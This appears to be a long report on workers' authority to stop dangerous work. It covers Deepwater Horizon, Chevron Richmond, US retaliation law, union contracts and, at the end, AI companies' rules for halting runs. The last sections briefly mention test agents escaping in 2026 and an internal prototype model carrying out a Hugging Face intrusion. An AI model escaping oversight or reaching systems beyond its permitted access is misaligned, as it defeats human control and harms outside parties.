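Managers may believe in these programmes on very little evidence. Furst met a safety manager who said a stop-work policy was a key reason for a construction company's better safety record. The manager had introduced the policy about ten years earlier, along with several other changes, but could not recall anyone ever stopping work. He had only anecdotes to support his claim, though he was sure the policy set the tone.

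He may have been partly right. Workers had told him about discussing safety with each other, and the policy might have encouraged those discussions. But the other changes or luck could equally explain the improvement.

Havinga and colleagues say that attempts to get more people to stop work have had "limited success". Much of their evidence comes from research on crew resource management, which began in aviation and trains teams to communicate and challenge one another. Some courses made people more willing to challenge a superior during exercises, but earlier reviews, including one by Havinga, did not find that the training as a whole made aviation or other industries safer. This is discouraging for companies that rely on assertiveness training, but it is only indirect evidence about stop-work authority, which gives workers a formal power as well as training in using it.

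If a stop-work programme prevented deaths, the effect would be difficult to detect at a single company. Wingate and colleagues put the death rate in American oil and gas extraction at 22 per 100,000 workers in 2019. At that rate, a company with 5,000 workers would expect about 11 deaths in ten years, or about 8 if the programme prevented a quarter of them. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, so a decade of the company's records would not show whether the programme had worked.

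Minor injuries are more common and would give researchers more data, but workers may not report them honestly. About 43 per cent of the oil and gas workers in the federal survey said their company had safety awards or incentives, and Wingate and colleagues warn that such schemes can lead workers to hide injuries. A stop-work programme could even raise the number of recorded injuries if it encouraged workers to report those they would previously have hidden.

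A convincing test would need many sites. A large company could introduce the programme at a randomly chosen half of them a year or two before the rest, and keep other safety measures the same. It would record injuries and the hazards behind each stop. It would also send observers to some sites to record hazards that should have led to a stop but didn't, since the stop records would leave these out.

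## Accidents where workers could have stopped the job

Official accident investigations describe missed stops in more detail than surveys can, because investigators question the people who were there and check their accounts against instrument records. Two of the fullest American examples are the investigations of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. In both cases, people had doubts about the work and had hours to act on them.

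### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was preparing to leave a well called Macondo. The crew had found oil and gas and was sealing the well so that it could go into production later. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed most of the people aboard. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people and injuring 17.

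Federal rules did not yet require stop-work authority offshore, so a worker's power to halt the job depended on company policy. According to gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, the federal Joint Investigation Team listed the crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause, so it evidently thought the crew had enough authority to do so. BP's well site leaders, who worked in day and night shifts, had the clearest authority. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes the well site leader as the designated decision-maker for the well.

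Months earlier, after four fatal accidents, Transocean had commissioned a review of safety culture in its North American division. The findings for the Deepwater Horizon were largely favourable. Almost everyone felt able to raise a safety concern and expected action if the rig's own managers could fix the problem, though workers thought they had little influence higher up in the company. The reviewers also said that workers would get full support if their concern was justified. That condition weakens the assurance, because someone looking at an ambiguous gauge doesn't yet know whether their concern is justified.

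The gauge was used in a negative pressure test. The weight of drilling mud keeps oil and gas from rising up a well. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, so they needed to know that the cement at the bottom would hold by itself. In the test, a crew removes some of the mud's weight, closes the blowout preventer (a set of valves on the seabed) to isolate the well from the fluid above, releases any trapped pressure, and monitors flow and pressure. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero.

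At about 5:00 p.m. the crew released the pressure in the drillpipe, but it rose again. The same thing happened when they released it at about 5:25. They then switched to the kill line, a separate pipe from the blowout preventer to the rig, where BP's drilling permit specified that the test be run. Nothing flowed from the kill line for 30 minutes, but the drillpipe still showed 1,400 pounds per square inch. Both pipes led to the same well, so their pressures should have matched. A dense fluid that the crew had pumped in earlier had probably plugged the kill line.

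The crew and the well site leaders discussed the mismatch for about 80 minutes. A toolpusher, a Transocean supervisor whom colleagues greatly respected, reportedly attributed it to a "bladder effect". The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) from President Obama's National Commission on the spill describes the theory that heavy fluid above the closed preventer was pressing down on it and squeezing the fluid below up the drillpipe. Investigators later found nothing to support this.

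The driller said he had seen such readings before, and BP's day leader deferred to the crew's experience. The night leader questioned the theory and, by his own account, the others teased him for it. He then relied on the kill-line test because the permit called for it, and counted 30 minutes without flow as a pass. He had taken part in about 50 of these tests and knew of none that had failed.

The crew had in effect already stopped, since they left the remaining mud in place until they judged that the well had passed. Nobody needed unusual courage to begin the pause. Their mistake was to resume work on the basis of an explanation that merely sounded plausible, when they should have required one they could check before removing the mud.

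A change of shift made this harder. The two BP leaders understood the test differently, and the night leader later testified that he would probably have acted differently if he had known what his colleague knew.

At 8:52 p.m. the night leader spoke by phone with a BP engineer onshore, mainly about a later step in sealing the well. The engineer told BP's investigators in July that he had said a properly arranged test could not leave pressure on the drillpipe and none on the kill line. The night leader answered that he was fully satisfied, and the engineer let the matter drop. Notes of the engineer's first interview, in May, do not mention this warning, so it is uncertain how plainly he gave it. The engineer had no authority over the night leader, and neither man seems to have regarded the call as a check on the test.

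The mudloggers, contractor's employees who monitored the well from a cabin one flight of stairs from the driller, were another possible check. Those on both shifts were uncomfortable with how much fluid the crew was moving between tanks, which can hide fluid coming up from the well. The day mudlogger said so, but the transfers continued. The night mudlogger did not raise this concern, though he asked about particular readings. When the pumps came on in an odd sequence at about 9:13, he phoned an assistant driller, who told him that the crew was just doing it that way and hung up.

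Nobody noticed oil and gas entering the well for almost an hour. Once mud erupted onto the deck, the crew had nine minutes to bring the well under control before the first explosion, and the right to stop work could no longer help them.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objects that the investigators who called the warning signs obvious were using computer models built after the accident and knew how it ended. This is a good defence of the crew's failure to notice the later inflow, but it is less convincing for the pressure test, because the crew found those readings strange enough to discuss for 80 minutes.

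The board's better explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The crew had regained control of this well several times during drilling, and the cement contractor had just reported that the cement job had gone well. Survivors recalled little or no discussion of whether the cement had failed.

### Chevron Richmond

At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012, an operator on a routine round of Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle 18 inches across that came from an insulated pipe 14 feet overhead. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), the pipe carried light gas oil at about 640°F, roughly the temperature at which the oil can ignite in air without a spark. The operator saw no way to isolate the pipe, so stopping the leak meant shutting down the whole crude unit,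 which would take hours.

Chevron's policy gave every individual the authority, and the responsibility, to stop work when something unsafe could lead to an accident. Over the next two and a half hours, the people at the scene had at least five occasions to use it:

- The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader counted about 40 drips a minute. They considered the leak serious but too small to justify a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department.
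- Inspectors reported that the pipe walls were thick enough to last until 2016. The group concluded that the damage was local, perhaps from rubbing against a support, and considered clamping the leak while oil kept flowing. To find the hole, they decided to strip off the insulation.
- Firefighters pulled at the insulation with a long hooked pole, and the pipe moved. The group judged this too dangerous and stopped, but only to have scaffolding built so that firefighters could do the same job by hand.
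- White vapour came out as the firefighters removed the metal cover. They carried on until oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet away from them.
- After the hose teams had put out that fire, they used jets of water to knock off more insulation. Oil began to spray from the pipe, and managers finally ordered a shutdown.

It was too late, and a cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen escaped just before the cloud ignited about two minutes later. The last, a firefighter sitting in an engine 65 feet from the leak, got out through the flames. Six employees had minor injuries. About 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

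The inspectors' reassurance was wrong because the thickness readings came from a neighbouring section of pipe. That section contained more silicon, which slows this type of corrosion, so it was in much better condition than the one that failed. The hooked pole may have punctured the weakened pipe. Some firefighters also believed the oil was at about 130°F, and interviews suggest that several would have objected if they had known the real temperature.

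Several people had doubts. Some recommended shutting the unit down but left the decision to the managers present, and nobody formally invoked stop-work authority. One employee said they favoured a shutdown, then walked away so that the head operator could decide. Another asked whether they should stop and think again, and was told that this was an emergency and the job had to be done immediately. "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself," this employee told investigators.

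Chevron's own surveys had already shown some of this reluctance. In 2008, 95 per cent of 389 operators and mechanics thought people should stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68 per cent said they would. Between 2008 and 2010, the share who thought stopping unsafe work could get you in trouble rose from 7 to 12 per cent.

The board also reports a significant fall, from 77 to 64 per cent, in the share of managers and engineers willing to stop anyone's unsafe work. That result is less reliable, because only 47 of them answered in 2008 and a gap this large would appear about one time in nine even if nothing had changed.

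Workers at Richmond had successfully used stop-work authority when somebody skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked in unsafe weather, and they could usually point to a rule. Chevron had no procedure for deciding when a leak required a shutdown, so anyone who wanted one had to persuade a large group. The United Steelworkers list the lack of written shutdown criteria among the reasons workers hesitate to stop work.

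In April 2010 operators at the refinery raised serious concerns about a leak of hot jet fuel, but the unit ran for two more days, until the leak became much worse and staff shut the unit down and repaired the pipe. People who remembered that episode could reasonably have concluded that the refinery tolerated leaks, usually without serious consequences.

The board's main remedy is to decide in advance when a unit must shut down. Under a protocol that Chevron wrote after the fire, a similar leak would require a shutdown regardless of who was present or what they thought of the pipe. The board also recommended that California give refinery workers the authority to stop work they considered unsafe until the employer resolved the problem or the regulator stepped in.

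### A stop that came in time

The ship's second officer in IMCA's safety notice, who stopped the lifting of a metal box with unmarked gear, faced a much easier decision than anyone at Macondo or Richmond. The officer could easily see that the markings were missing and compare the gear with a known requirement, without having to diagnose anything or predict an accident.

The officer also made the client prove that the gear was sound. At Richmond, people who wanted a shutdown had to persuade managers that the pipe was unsafe, which nobody could do without looking under the insulation.

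The officer's rank and the low cost of stopping probably helped too. The officer was stopping outsiders from loading the officer's own ship, and leaving a box on the quay is immediate, cheap and safe, whereas shutting down a crude unit is slow, expensive and risky. Nobody can know whether the box would have fallen, so the case shows a well-run stop but doesn't prove that it prevented an accident.

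### Four ways to miss a stop

All four of the following failures occurred in both accidents, sometimes within the same hour.

| What went wrong | Deepwater Horizon | Richmond | What a halt right can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the danger | Oil and gas entered the well unnoticed for almost an hour | Nobody knew how thin the leaking pipe was | Almost nothing |
| Someone saw it and kept quiet | The night mudlogger did not mention his unease about the fluid transfers | Some people helping to strip the insulation were uneasy but did not call a halt | Help, if they trust that they will not suffer for it |
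| Someone spoke and was overruled | The day mudlogger objected, and the transfers continued | An employee asked to stop and was told it was an emergency | Most, if the person uses it |
| The people present wrongly agreed that it was safe | The crew accepted the bladder effect | The group believed that the pipe was sound enough to work on | Little, unless someone still disagrees |

Stop-work authority helps most when a worker has raised a concern and been overruled, because it lets the worker decide instead of only advising. Yet the employee at Richmond who was told to carry on already had that authority. Using it would have meant defying a manager in front of a large group during what everyone called an emergency. A better rule might require supervisors to treat a serious question such as "shouldn't we shut this down?" as a stop, even if nobody uses the official words. Both employees quoted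 by investigators had said enough to trigger such a rule.

The right to stop work addresses only some of the reasons workers keep quiet. Credible protection from punishment might have persuaded a worker who feared getting into trouble to speak up. It would have helped the night mudlogger less. He had several plausible answers to his questions and could not see what the drillers were doing, so he needed better information as well as more confidence.

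When everyone agrees that the work is safe, nobody has a reason to use stop-work authority. A fixed criterion would have been more useful on the Deepwater Horizon. If the procedure had said that any unexplained pressure on the drillpipe meant a failed test, and that only an engineer outside the crew could accept an explanation, the toolpusher would have had to defend his theory to a sceptical reviewer. BP's onshore engineer was well placed to review it, but that was not his job.

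When nobody sees the danger, preventing an accident depends on instruments, inspection and design. At Richmond, that meant measuring every section of the pipe, or using a more resistant steel, years before the leak. The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 seems to be another case where nobody saw the danger.

Employers may be tempted to blame accidents on workers who lacked the courage to stop the job. After four workers died at the Tosco Avon refinery in California in 1999, its management stated that workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that good planning prevents more accidents than stop-work authority, because a worker who stops a job midway may have to contradict a supervisor while contractors stand idle at the company's expense. The United Steelworkers want contracts to forbid employers from blaming workers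 for not stopping a job.

### What accident reports leave out

These investigations cannot show how often stop-work authority succeeds, because a successful stop usually prevents the accident that would have been investigated. Suppose workers at one company face 1,000 dangerous jobs and stop 900 of them, and two of the other 100 end in disaster. Workers at a second company face 100 dangerous jobs and stop none, and two end in disaster. Investigators would write two reports on each company, and all four would describe workers who had the power to stop the job and did not use it, even though workers at the first company stopped 90 per cent of their dangerous jobs.

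The same problem affects the warning signs. Other crews have presumably explained away odd pressure readings on wells that turned out to be sound, but no investigator counted those cases. Without that count, nobody can say how strong a warning the readings at Macondo were, or how many false stops a stricter rule would have caused.

The witness accounts are also imperfect evidence. Some of those most involved in discussing the pressure test died in the explosion, others declined to testify, and the remaining accounts often conflict. The Richmond employees described their doubts after the fire, and hindsight may have made those doubts seem firmer than they had been.

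The reports are still good evidence that workers can have a formal right to stop a job and not use it, even when people are openly worried. Measuring how often that happens would also require records from days without accidents. A drilling company could, for example, collect every pressure test with an unexpected reading, including those on wells that never leaked, and count how often the crew refused to continue until someone found the cause.

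## Legal protection for industrial workers who refuse or stop work

At Richmond, one employee hesitated to stop the job for fear of criticism. American law gives such a worker some protection, but more for refusing a task than for stopping other people's work. That protection mostly takes effect after the worker has lost pay or a job.

### Whirlpool v. Marshall

The leading U.S. case on refusing dangerous work is the Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). It began at an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where conveyors carried parts overhead and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week clearing the screen. They usually stood on its iron frames but sometimes had to step onto the mesh. Several had fallen partly through it, and one had survived a fall to the floor. Whirlpool started installing heavier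 mesh, but on 28 June 1974 a worker fell to his death in an area that still had the old mesh.

The company then banned workers from standing on the screen or the frames and had them stand on raised platforms and use hooks instead. Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was dangerous. They complained to the maintenance superintendent, and two days later they asked the plant's safety director how to contact the local OSHA office. The director told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the details. Deemer spoke to OSHA the same day.

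On the following night shift, their foreman walked on some of the frames and then told the two men to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. The order apparently broke the company's new rule. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours and put written reprimands in their files.

The Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool. The trial court found that the men's fear was genuine and the danger real, but it ruled that OSHA had no power to protect their refusal. An appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld OSHA's regulation. The justices reasoned that Congress had passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act to prevent deaths, so it would be strange if the act forbade workers from walking away from a deadly hazard when they had no other option.

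The regulation protects a refusal only if all of these conditions hold:

- The worker refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person in the same position would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual legal channels, such as an OSHA inspection.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger and the employer has not done so.

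A worker can be wrong about the hazard and still meet these conditions, because the test is what a reasonable person would have thought at the time. But the test probably excludes many stops that the expected-cost rule would justify. A 1 per cent chance of an explosion can be a good reason to pause a job for ten minutes, yet a court might not consider it a real danger of death.

The ruling does not entitle workers to pay for the work they refuse. Congress had dropped a proposal, nicknamed "strike with pay", that would in some cases have let workers avoid toxic substances on full wages. The U.S. Supreme Court said that OSHA's regulation only stops employers from treating workers who refuse a task less favourably than others in a similar position. The reprimands clearly broke that rule. The justices left the trial court to decide whether withholding six hours' pay also broke it.

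The ruling gives workers no power over anyone else's work either. Deemer and Cornwell could stay off the screen, but they could not order their colleagues off it or make Whirlpool repair it. This limit helped persuade the Court to uphold the regulation. Whirlpool had argued that OSHA was letting workers shut down a plant, a power Congress had refused even to government officials. The justices answered that a worker's own refusal was very different from a shutdown.

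A worker who halts a colleague's crane lift has less legal protection than one who refuses to stand under it. The law may protect the warning as a safety complaint, but probably not the order to stop. The regulation would not protect someone worried only about harm to the public, as an AI engineer might be.

Even a worker who only refuses work risks punishment, because the employer can legally punish the refusal if a court later finds it unreasonable or in bad faith.

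### Section 11(c)

OSHA based its regulation on section 11(c) of the act, which forbids employers to punish workers for making safety complaints, testifying or exercising any other right under the act. A worker has 30 days after the retaliation to complain to OSHA, according to Whistleblower Network News' *First Year of Pandemic Led to Record Number of OSHA Whistleblower Retaliation*. That is very little time for someone who has just lost a job and may never have heard of section 11(c). If the case reaches court and succeeds, the remedies include reinstatement and back pay.

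A worker who files a complaint doesn't control how OSHA handles it. According to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by the employer-side law firm Conn Maciel Carey, an OSHA investigator first checks that the complaint meets the basic legal requirements. The employer then gives its side, and the worker can reply. The investigator may interview witnesses, review documents and, in some cases, try to arrange a settlement.

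If the investigator finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, the case goes to the Labor Department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the worker can ask for an internal review, but cannot sue the employer under section 11(c). Some states let workers sue under state law. Elsewhere, a worker with a good case may get nothing because government lawyers chose not to pursue it. Whistleblower Network News reports that many whistleblower advocates consider section 11(c) outdated and ineffective.

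### Workers who act together

Workers are often better protected if they refuse work as a group. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962) concerned seven machinists who were fired for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop after its furnace broke down. The Supreme Court ruled the firings illegal, and the machinists did not have to show that walking out was a reasonable response to the cold or that anyone's life was at risk.

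Workers have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act. The board's lawyers then decide whether to prosecute. Even when an employer cannot fire strikers, it can often hire permanent replacements for them. The act also excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so a foreman could be fired for joining a walkout even if the act protects his crew.

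Unions commonly promise not to strike while a contract is in force. Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act makes an exception for employees who stop work in good faith because conditions are "abnormally dangerous". In *Gateway Coal v. Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the union must have objective evidence of the danger. A unionised crew that has promised not to strike may therefore need stronger evidence to walk out than a non-union crew.

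### Nuclear workers

Nuclear workers are covered by a separate law, 42 U.S.C. 5851 (*Employee protection*), which is in most respects much stronger than section 11(c). It bars employers from punishing a worker for reporting a suspected violation of nuclear law, or for refusing to take part in an unlawful practice if the worker has told the employer what is illegal about it.

The protection applies even if nobody is in immediate danger. A technician could refuse to sign for a weld inspection that never took place, even if the weld would probably hold for decades. This part of the law does not cover refusing a dangerous task that breaks no nuclear rule. For that, the technician would have to rely on section 11(c) or labour law.

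Workers have 180 days to complain, up from 30 before Congress amended the law in 1992. They need to show only that their report or refusal was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them in the same way anyway. Section 11(c) instead requires workers to show that they would not have been punished without the protected act, which is harder when the employer can point to a poor appraisal or a late arrival.

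A nuclear worker who wins a retaliation case gets the job back with back pay, can recover legal costs and may receive compensation for other losses. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within a year, the worker can start again in federal court. The NRC may not use a pending retaliation case as a reason to delay action on a serious hazard the worker reported. The law does not protect workers who deliberately cause a violation on their own initiative.

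The NRC has a matching rule for reactor licensees, 10 CFR 50.7. The acts it protects include refusing to engage in unlawful practices (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The rule gives the NRC its own grounds to investigate retaliation and fine the company responsible. *Clarification of NRC Civil Penalty Authority Over Contractors and Subcontractors* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007) states that the agency can fine contractors as well as the plant's owner. Workers who want their jobs back must still go to the Labor Department, because a fine does not reinstate them.

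### Offshore workers

The offshore stop-work rule promises that workers who stop work will not face reprisal, but no retaliation law backs that promise. According to the United Steelworkers, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the rule "does not sufficiently prohibit reprisal". OSHA enforces separate retaliation statutes for nuclear plants, railroads, airlines and pipelines, but none for offshore drilling. In July 2010, three months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the House of Representatives passed a bill to create one, but the Senate never did.

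The nearest substitute is the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects seamen in some cases when they refuse to work. Crew members on a floating drilling rig may qualify as seamen, but workers on a fixed platform usually do not.

Section 11(c) may help platform workers, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act extends to the outer continental shelf. But it protects rights under that act, and the offshore stop-work rule was issued under a different act. Section 11(c) probably doesn't protect a worker who is fired for stopping a job that threatens to pollute the sea, even though the offshore rule authorises the stop.

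The Chemical Safety Board contrasted the American rule, which gives offshore workers a duty to stop dangerous work, with the British and Norwegian rules, which do not. In Norway, a safety representative chosen by the workforce can halt dangerous work and is not liable for the employer's losses. American offshore workers have no such assurance about liability.

### How complaints turn out

In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 retaliation complaints under the laws it enforces. It accepted 3,352 of them (about 24 per cent) for investigation and completed 3,245 investigations. About 70 per cent of the complaints it receives fall under section 11(c).

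Few of the complaints OSHA investigates end with a formal finding of retaliation. In fiscal 2023, it closed 2,688 cases under section 11(c) and found that 12 had merit, fewer than one in 200. Another 675, or 25 per cent, were settled. Combining OSHA's figures for fiscal 2018 to 2023 reduces the effect of year-to-year variation, especially for nuclear cases, which are rare.

| Law | Cases closed | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to federal court |
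|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | 12,957 | 0.8% | 27% | 54% | 19% | Not available |
| Nuclear | 159 | 1.3% | 27% | 57% | 11% | 4% |
| Railroad | 1,318 | 1.5% | 13% | 68% | 9% | 9% |

These figures make the Arkansas yardman's victory look very unusual. In fiscal 2023, OSHA found merit in one of 177 railroad cases.

The low merit rate probably understates how many workers had valid complaints, because an employer facing strong evidence has good reason to settle before OSHA reaches a finding. But some employers also settle weak cases to avoid the expense of fighting them. Without the terms of the settlements, nobody can tell how many workers got their jobs back and how many accepted a few weeks' pay. The figures also combine workers who refused or stopped a job with the many who only reported something, so they do not show how refusals turn out.

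Nuclear workers did hardly better than workers under section 11(c), which is surprising given how much stronger their law is. This may be partly because the law's main advantages, a hearing and access to federal court, come after OSHA has finished its investigation. A strong law may also deter the most blatant retaliation, leaving OSHA with harder cases. The 159 nuclear cases are too few to settle the question.

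Delay is a serious problem for a worker who needs a job now. The yardman waited about two years for OSHA's order. Section 11(c) requires OSHA to finish an investigation within 90 days, but Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit* reports that investigations took an average of 279 days to close in early 2020, compared with 238 in a 2015 audit.

The average age of open investigations has since fallen, from 187 days in fiscal 2024 to 151 in 2025, after OSHA sent special teams to work through its oldest cases. The average wait for workers who had asked for a review of a dismissed complaint fell from 332 days to 85. Both averages cover cases still awaiting a decision, so the full time from complaint to result is longer.

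Audits have also found poor investigations. The Labor Department's inspector general examined OSHA's office for California, Nevada, Arizona and Hawaii after a whistleblower alleged misconduct there. Schweller (2020) reports in *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems* that the auditors found no misconduct, but that 96 per cent of the investigations lacked at least one essential element. According to Whistleblower Network News, 88 per cent were late, by an average of 634 days.

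An earlier audit suggests the problem began earlier and affected more than one office. In the year to October 2009, about 80 per cent of investigations under three of the laws missed an essential step, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. An investigator who skips a step can easily miss retaliation, so some workers whose complaints OSHA dismissed may well have had good cases.

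OSHA's whistleblower staff shrank from 145 in fiscal 2023 to 114 in 2026. In its 2027 budget request, OSHA proposes moving enforcement of every whistleblower law it handles except section 11(c), along with 38 of those staff, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. OSHA says the other laws slow its work and expects to handle safety complaints faster without them. Nuclear and railroad workers would then depend on an office with no record of handling such cases. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey says it is unclear who would investigate a complaint that falls under both section 11(c) and another law.

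### Union contracts

A union contract can protect a stop while it is happening, which none of these statutes does well. The United Steelworkers dedicated their guide to Gerard Borne, a local member who led the union's work with managers on a stop-work process at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana. The union says this work inspired the guide, which includes a 2021 agreement from Delaware City Refining in Delaware but not the Norco agreement.

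At Delaware City, any employee who believes in good faith that work is unsafe can stop a job, task or operation. The employee then tells a supervisor and a union steward. The supervisor reviews the hazard with the employee and can bring in senior managers and members of the union's safety committee. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the department manager and the president of the local union assess the situation and report to the refinery manager. If the work proves unsafe, management must keep everyone off it until it is safe.

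The Delaware City agreement guarantees pay, seniority and benefits to the person who refuses and to everyone else affected, even if the hazard turns out not to exist. Colleagues therefore have less reason to resent someone who makes an honest mistake. Under *Whirlpool*, a worker can lose a night's wages even when the hazard is real.

The agreement's weak point is that it doesn't specify who decides if the refinery manager and the union president disagree. In practice, the manager presumably does.

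Under the Cleveland-Cliffs contract, the arbitrator settles a disagreement over a work refusal by deciding whether the worker acted in good faith and whether the condition was unsafe. If the condition was unsafe, the arbitrator orders the company to correct it before the worker returns, and the company makes up any lost earnings. A worker who acted in good faith but was wrong about the condition cannot be disciplined, though the contract does not promise back pay.

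The union's model clause combines the two agreements. Workers keep their pay whether or not they were right about the hazard, and an arbitrator hears disputes. If the arbitrator finds that a worker acted in good faith but faced no hazard, the worker goes back to the job. The union also recommends closing the largest gap in the right to refuse by barring management from giving the disputed job to a more willing worker, or to the next shift, until the employee, the union and the employer are all satisfied that it is safe.

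OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* warns that the agency cannot enforce these contract rights. The union has to enforce them, usually through a grievance, which is a formal complaint under the contract. Labour law can also protect a worker who refuses alone. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a truck because he thought its brakes were faulty, and his union's contract let drivers refuse unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that a worker who honestly and reasonably relies on such a clause is acting together with the colleagues who won it, even if he refuses alone.

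Most American workers have no such clause, since only about 6 per cent of those in the private sector belong to a union.

### Whether unions make these rights work better

The United Steelworkers argue that employers are much less likely to retaliate when workers act through a union, but they offer no figures. The best evidence that unions improve safety comes from coal mining. Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) compared union and non-union underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. After allowing for other differences between the mines, Morantz estimated that unionisation was associated with 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths.

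Union mines nevertheless reported more injuries in total. Morantz attributes this to differences between union and nonunion mines in how readily miners and managers report minor injuries. Serious injuries are a better measure of safety because they are harder to hide. The pattern suggests that union miners are more willing to speak up, which should also make them more willing to refuse dangerous work.

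Federal mining law gives union and non-union miners the same right to refuse work, so a difference in legal rights cannot explain the results. But the study did not count refusals. Unions also send trained representatives on inspections and press for better equipment, and either practice could have saved more lives than the right to refuse did. Earlier studies, covering the 1970s and 1980s, found no safety benefit from unions in coal mining.

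### International law and the Canadian procedure

The main international rule is Article 13 of Convention 155, adopted in 1981 by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. It protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to life or health. Unlike OSHA's regulation, it does not require them to show that there was no time to call an inspector. Under Article 19, workers must report the danger to their supervisor, and the employer cannot order them back while it continues.

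Each country decides what counts as an undue consequence, so the convention doesn't guarantee pay or a deadline for resolving disputes. The United States has not ratified it.

Under Canada's federal procedure, which covers industries such as railways, airlines and banking, a refusal to work leads to an investigation of whether the danger is real, a question American law usually leaves for later. The worker reports the refusal to the employer, which must investigate. If the two disagree, the workplace safety committee investigates, with at least one member from each side. If the worker still refuses, a government official examines the hazard and rules on it.

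An official who finds a danger can order the employer to correct it, and the worker can stay off the job until the employer complies. If the official finds no danger, the worker must return to work but can appeal to a labour board. Employees idled by the refusal normally receive their wages until the end of the shift. The employer can punish a refusal only after the investigations and appeals are over, and only if it can show that the worker deliberately abused the right.

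This arrangement is much better for a worker who is honestly unsure. Officials found no danger in most of the disputed refusals they examined in the decade before 2013, but a worker who had refused honestly would usually have had to go back to work rather than lose the job. Workers cannot use the procedure when refusing would directly endanger someone else or when the danger is a normal part of the job. It also depends on an official who can reach the site and understand the hazard while the work is still stopped.

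## How AI companies stop training and testing now

When a worker on a Canadian federal railway refuses a dangerous job and the employer disagrees, a government official can examine the hazard before work resumes. No American official has a comparable role at an AI company. The company's own rules largely determine who can stop a training or evaluation run and who can restart it. The published rules cover model releases in far more detail than runs already under way.

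### Who can stop what

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is the fullest set of published rules. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and the more severe Critical, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, so a finding of Critical capability can hold up training as well as release.

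The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under the framework, the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. An offshore crew, by contrast, stops the job first and then works out how much of it had to stop.

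A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers emergencies. The company wrote it mainly to meet Californian and European law. Staff can report a suspected incident, and response teams investigate and contain it if necessary.

The table combines these two documents with the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

| Who at OpenAI | Power over a release | Power over a run in progress |
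|---|---|---|
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards, up to halting the release | Oversees the company's safety practices |
| Company leadership | Makes the final decision | Makes the final decision on safeguards during development |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Recommends, mainly for models at or near Critical capability |
| Incident response teams | None specified | Can contain an incident |
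| Other employees | Can raise concerns | Can report a problem to the response teams |

The board committee has strong power over releases, but its members are unlikely to be watching if a test goes wrong outside working hours. Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework. This may help them argue for a stop, but it doesn't give them the authority to order one.

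The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so a release gate would not have caught it. The framework lets the company review a model during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk, but somebody has to see the need for a review.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied more on one designated official. Under the 2024 version, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions that depended on a model's measured capabilities, and staff could report breaches to that officer anonymously. Anthropic had also promised to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it "dialed back that language" in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

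The old promise bound the company but gave no individual researcher the power to invoke it. A worried researcher could still cite it, and workers in the gas industry found it useful to have something in writing when they wanted to stop a job. A weaker promise is less help to a researcher arguing for a stop.

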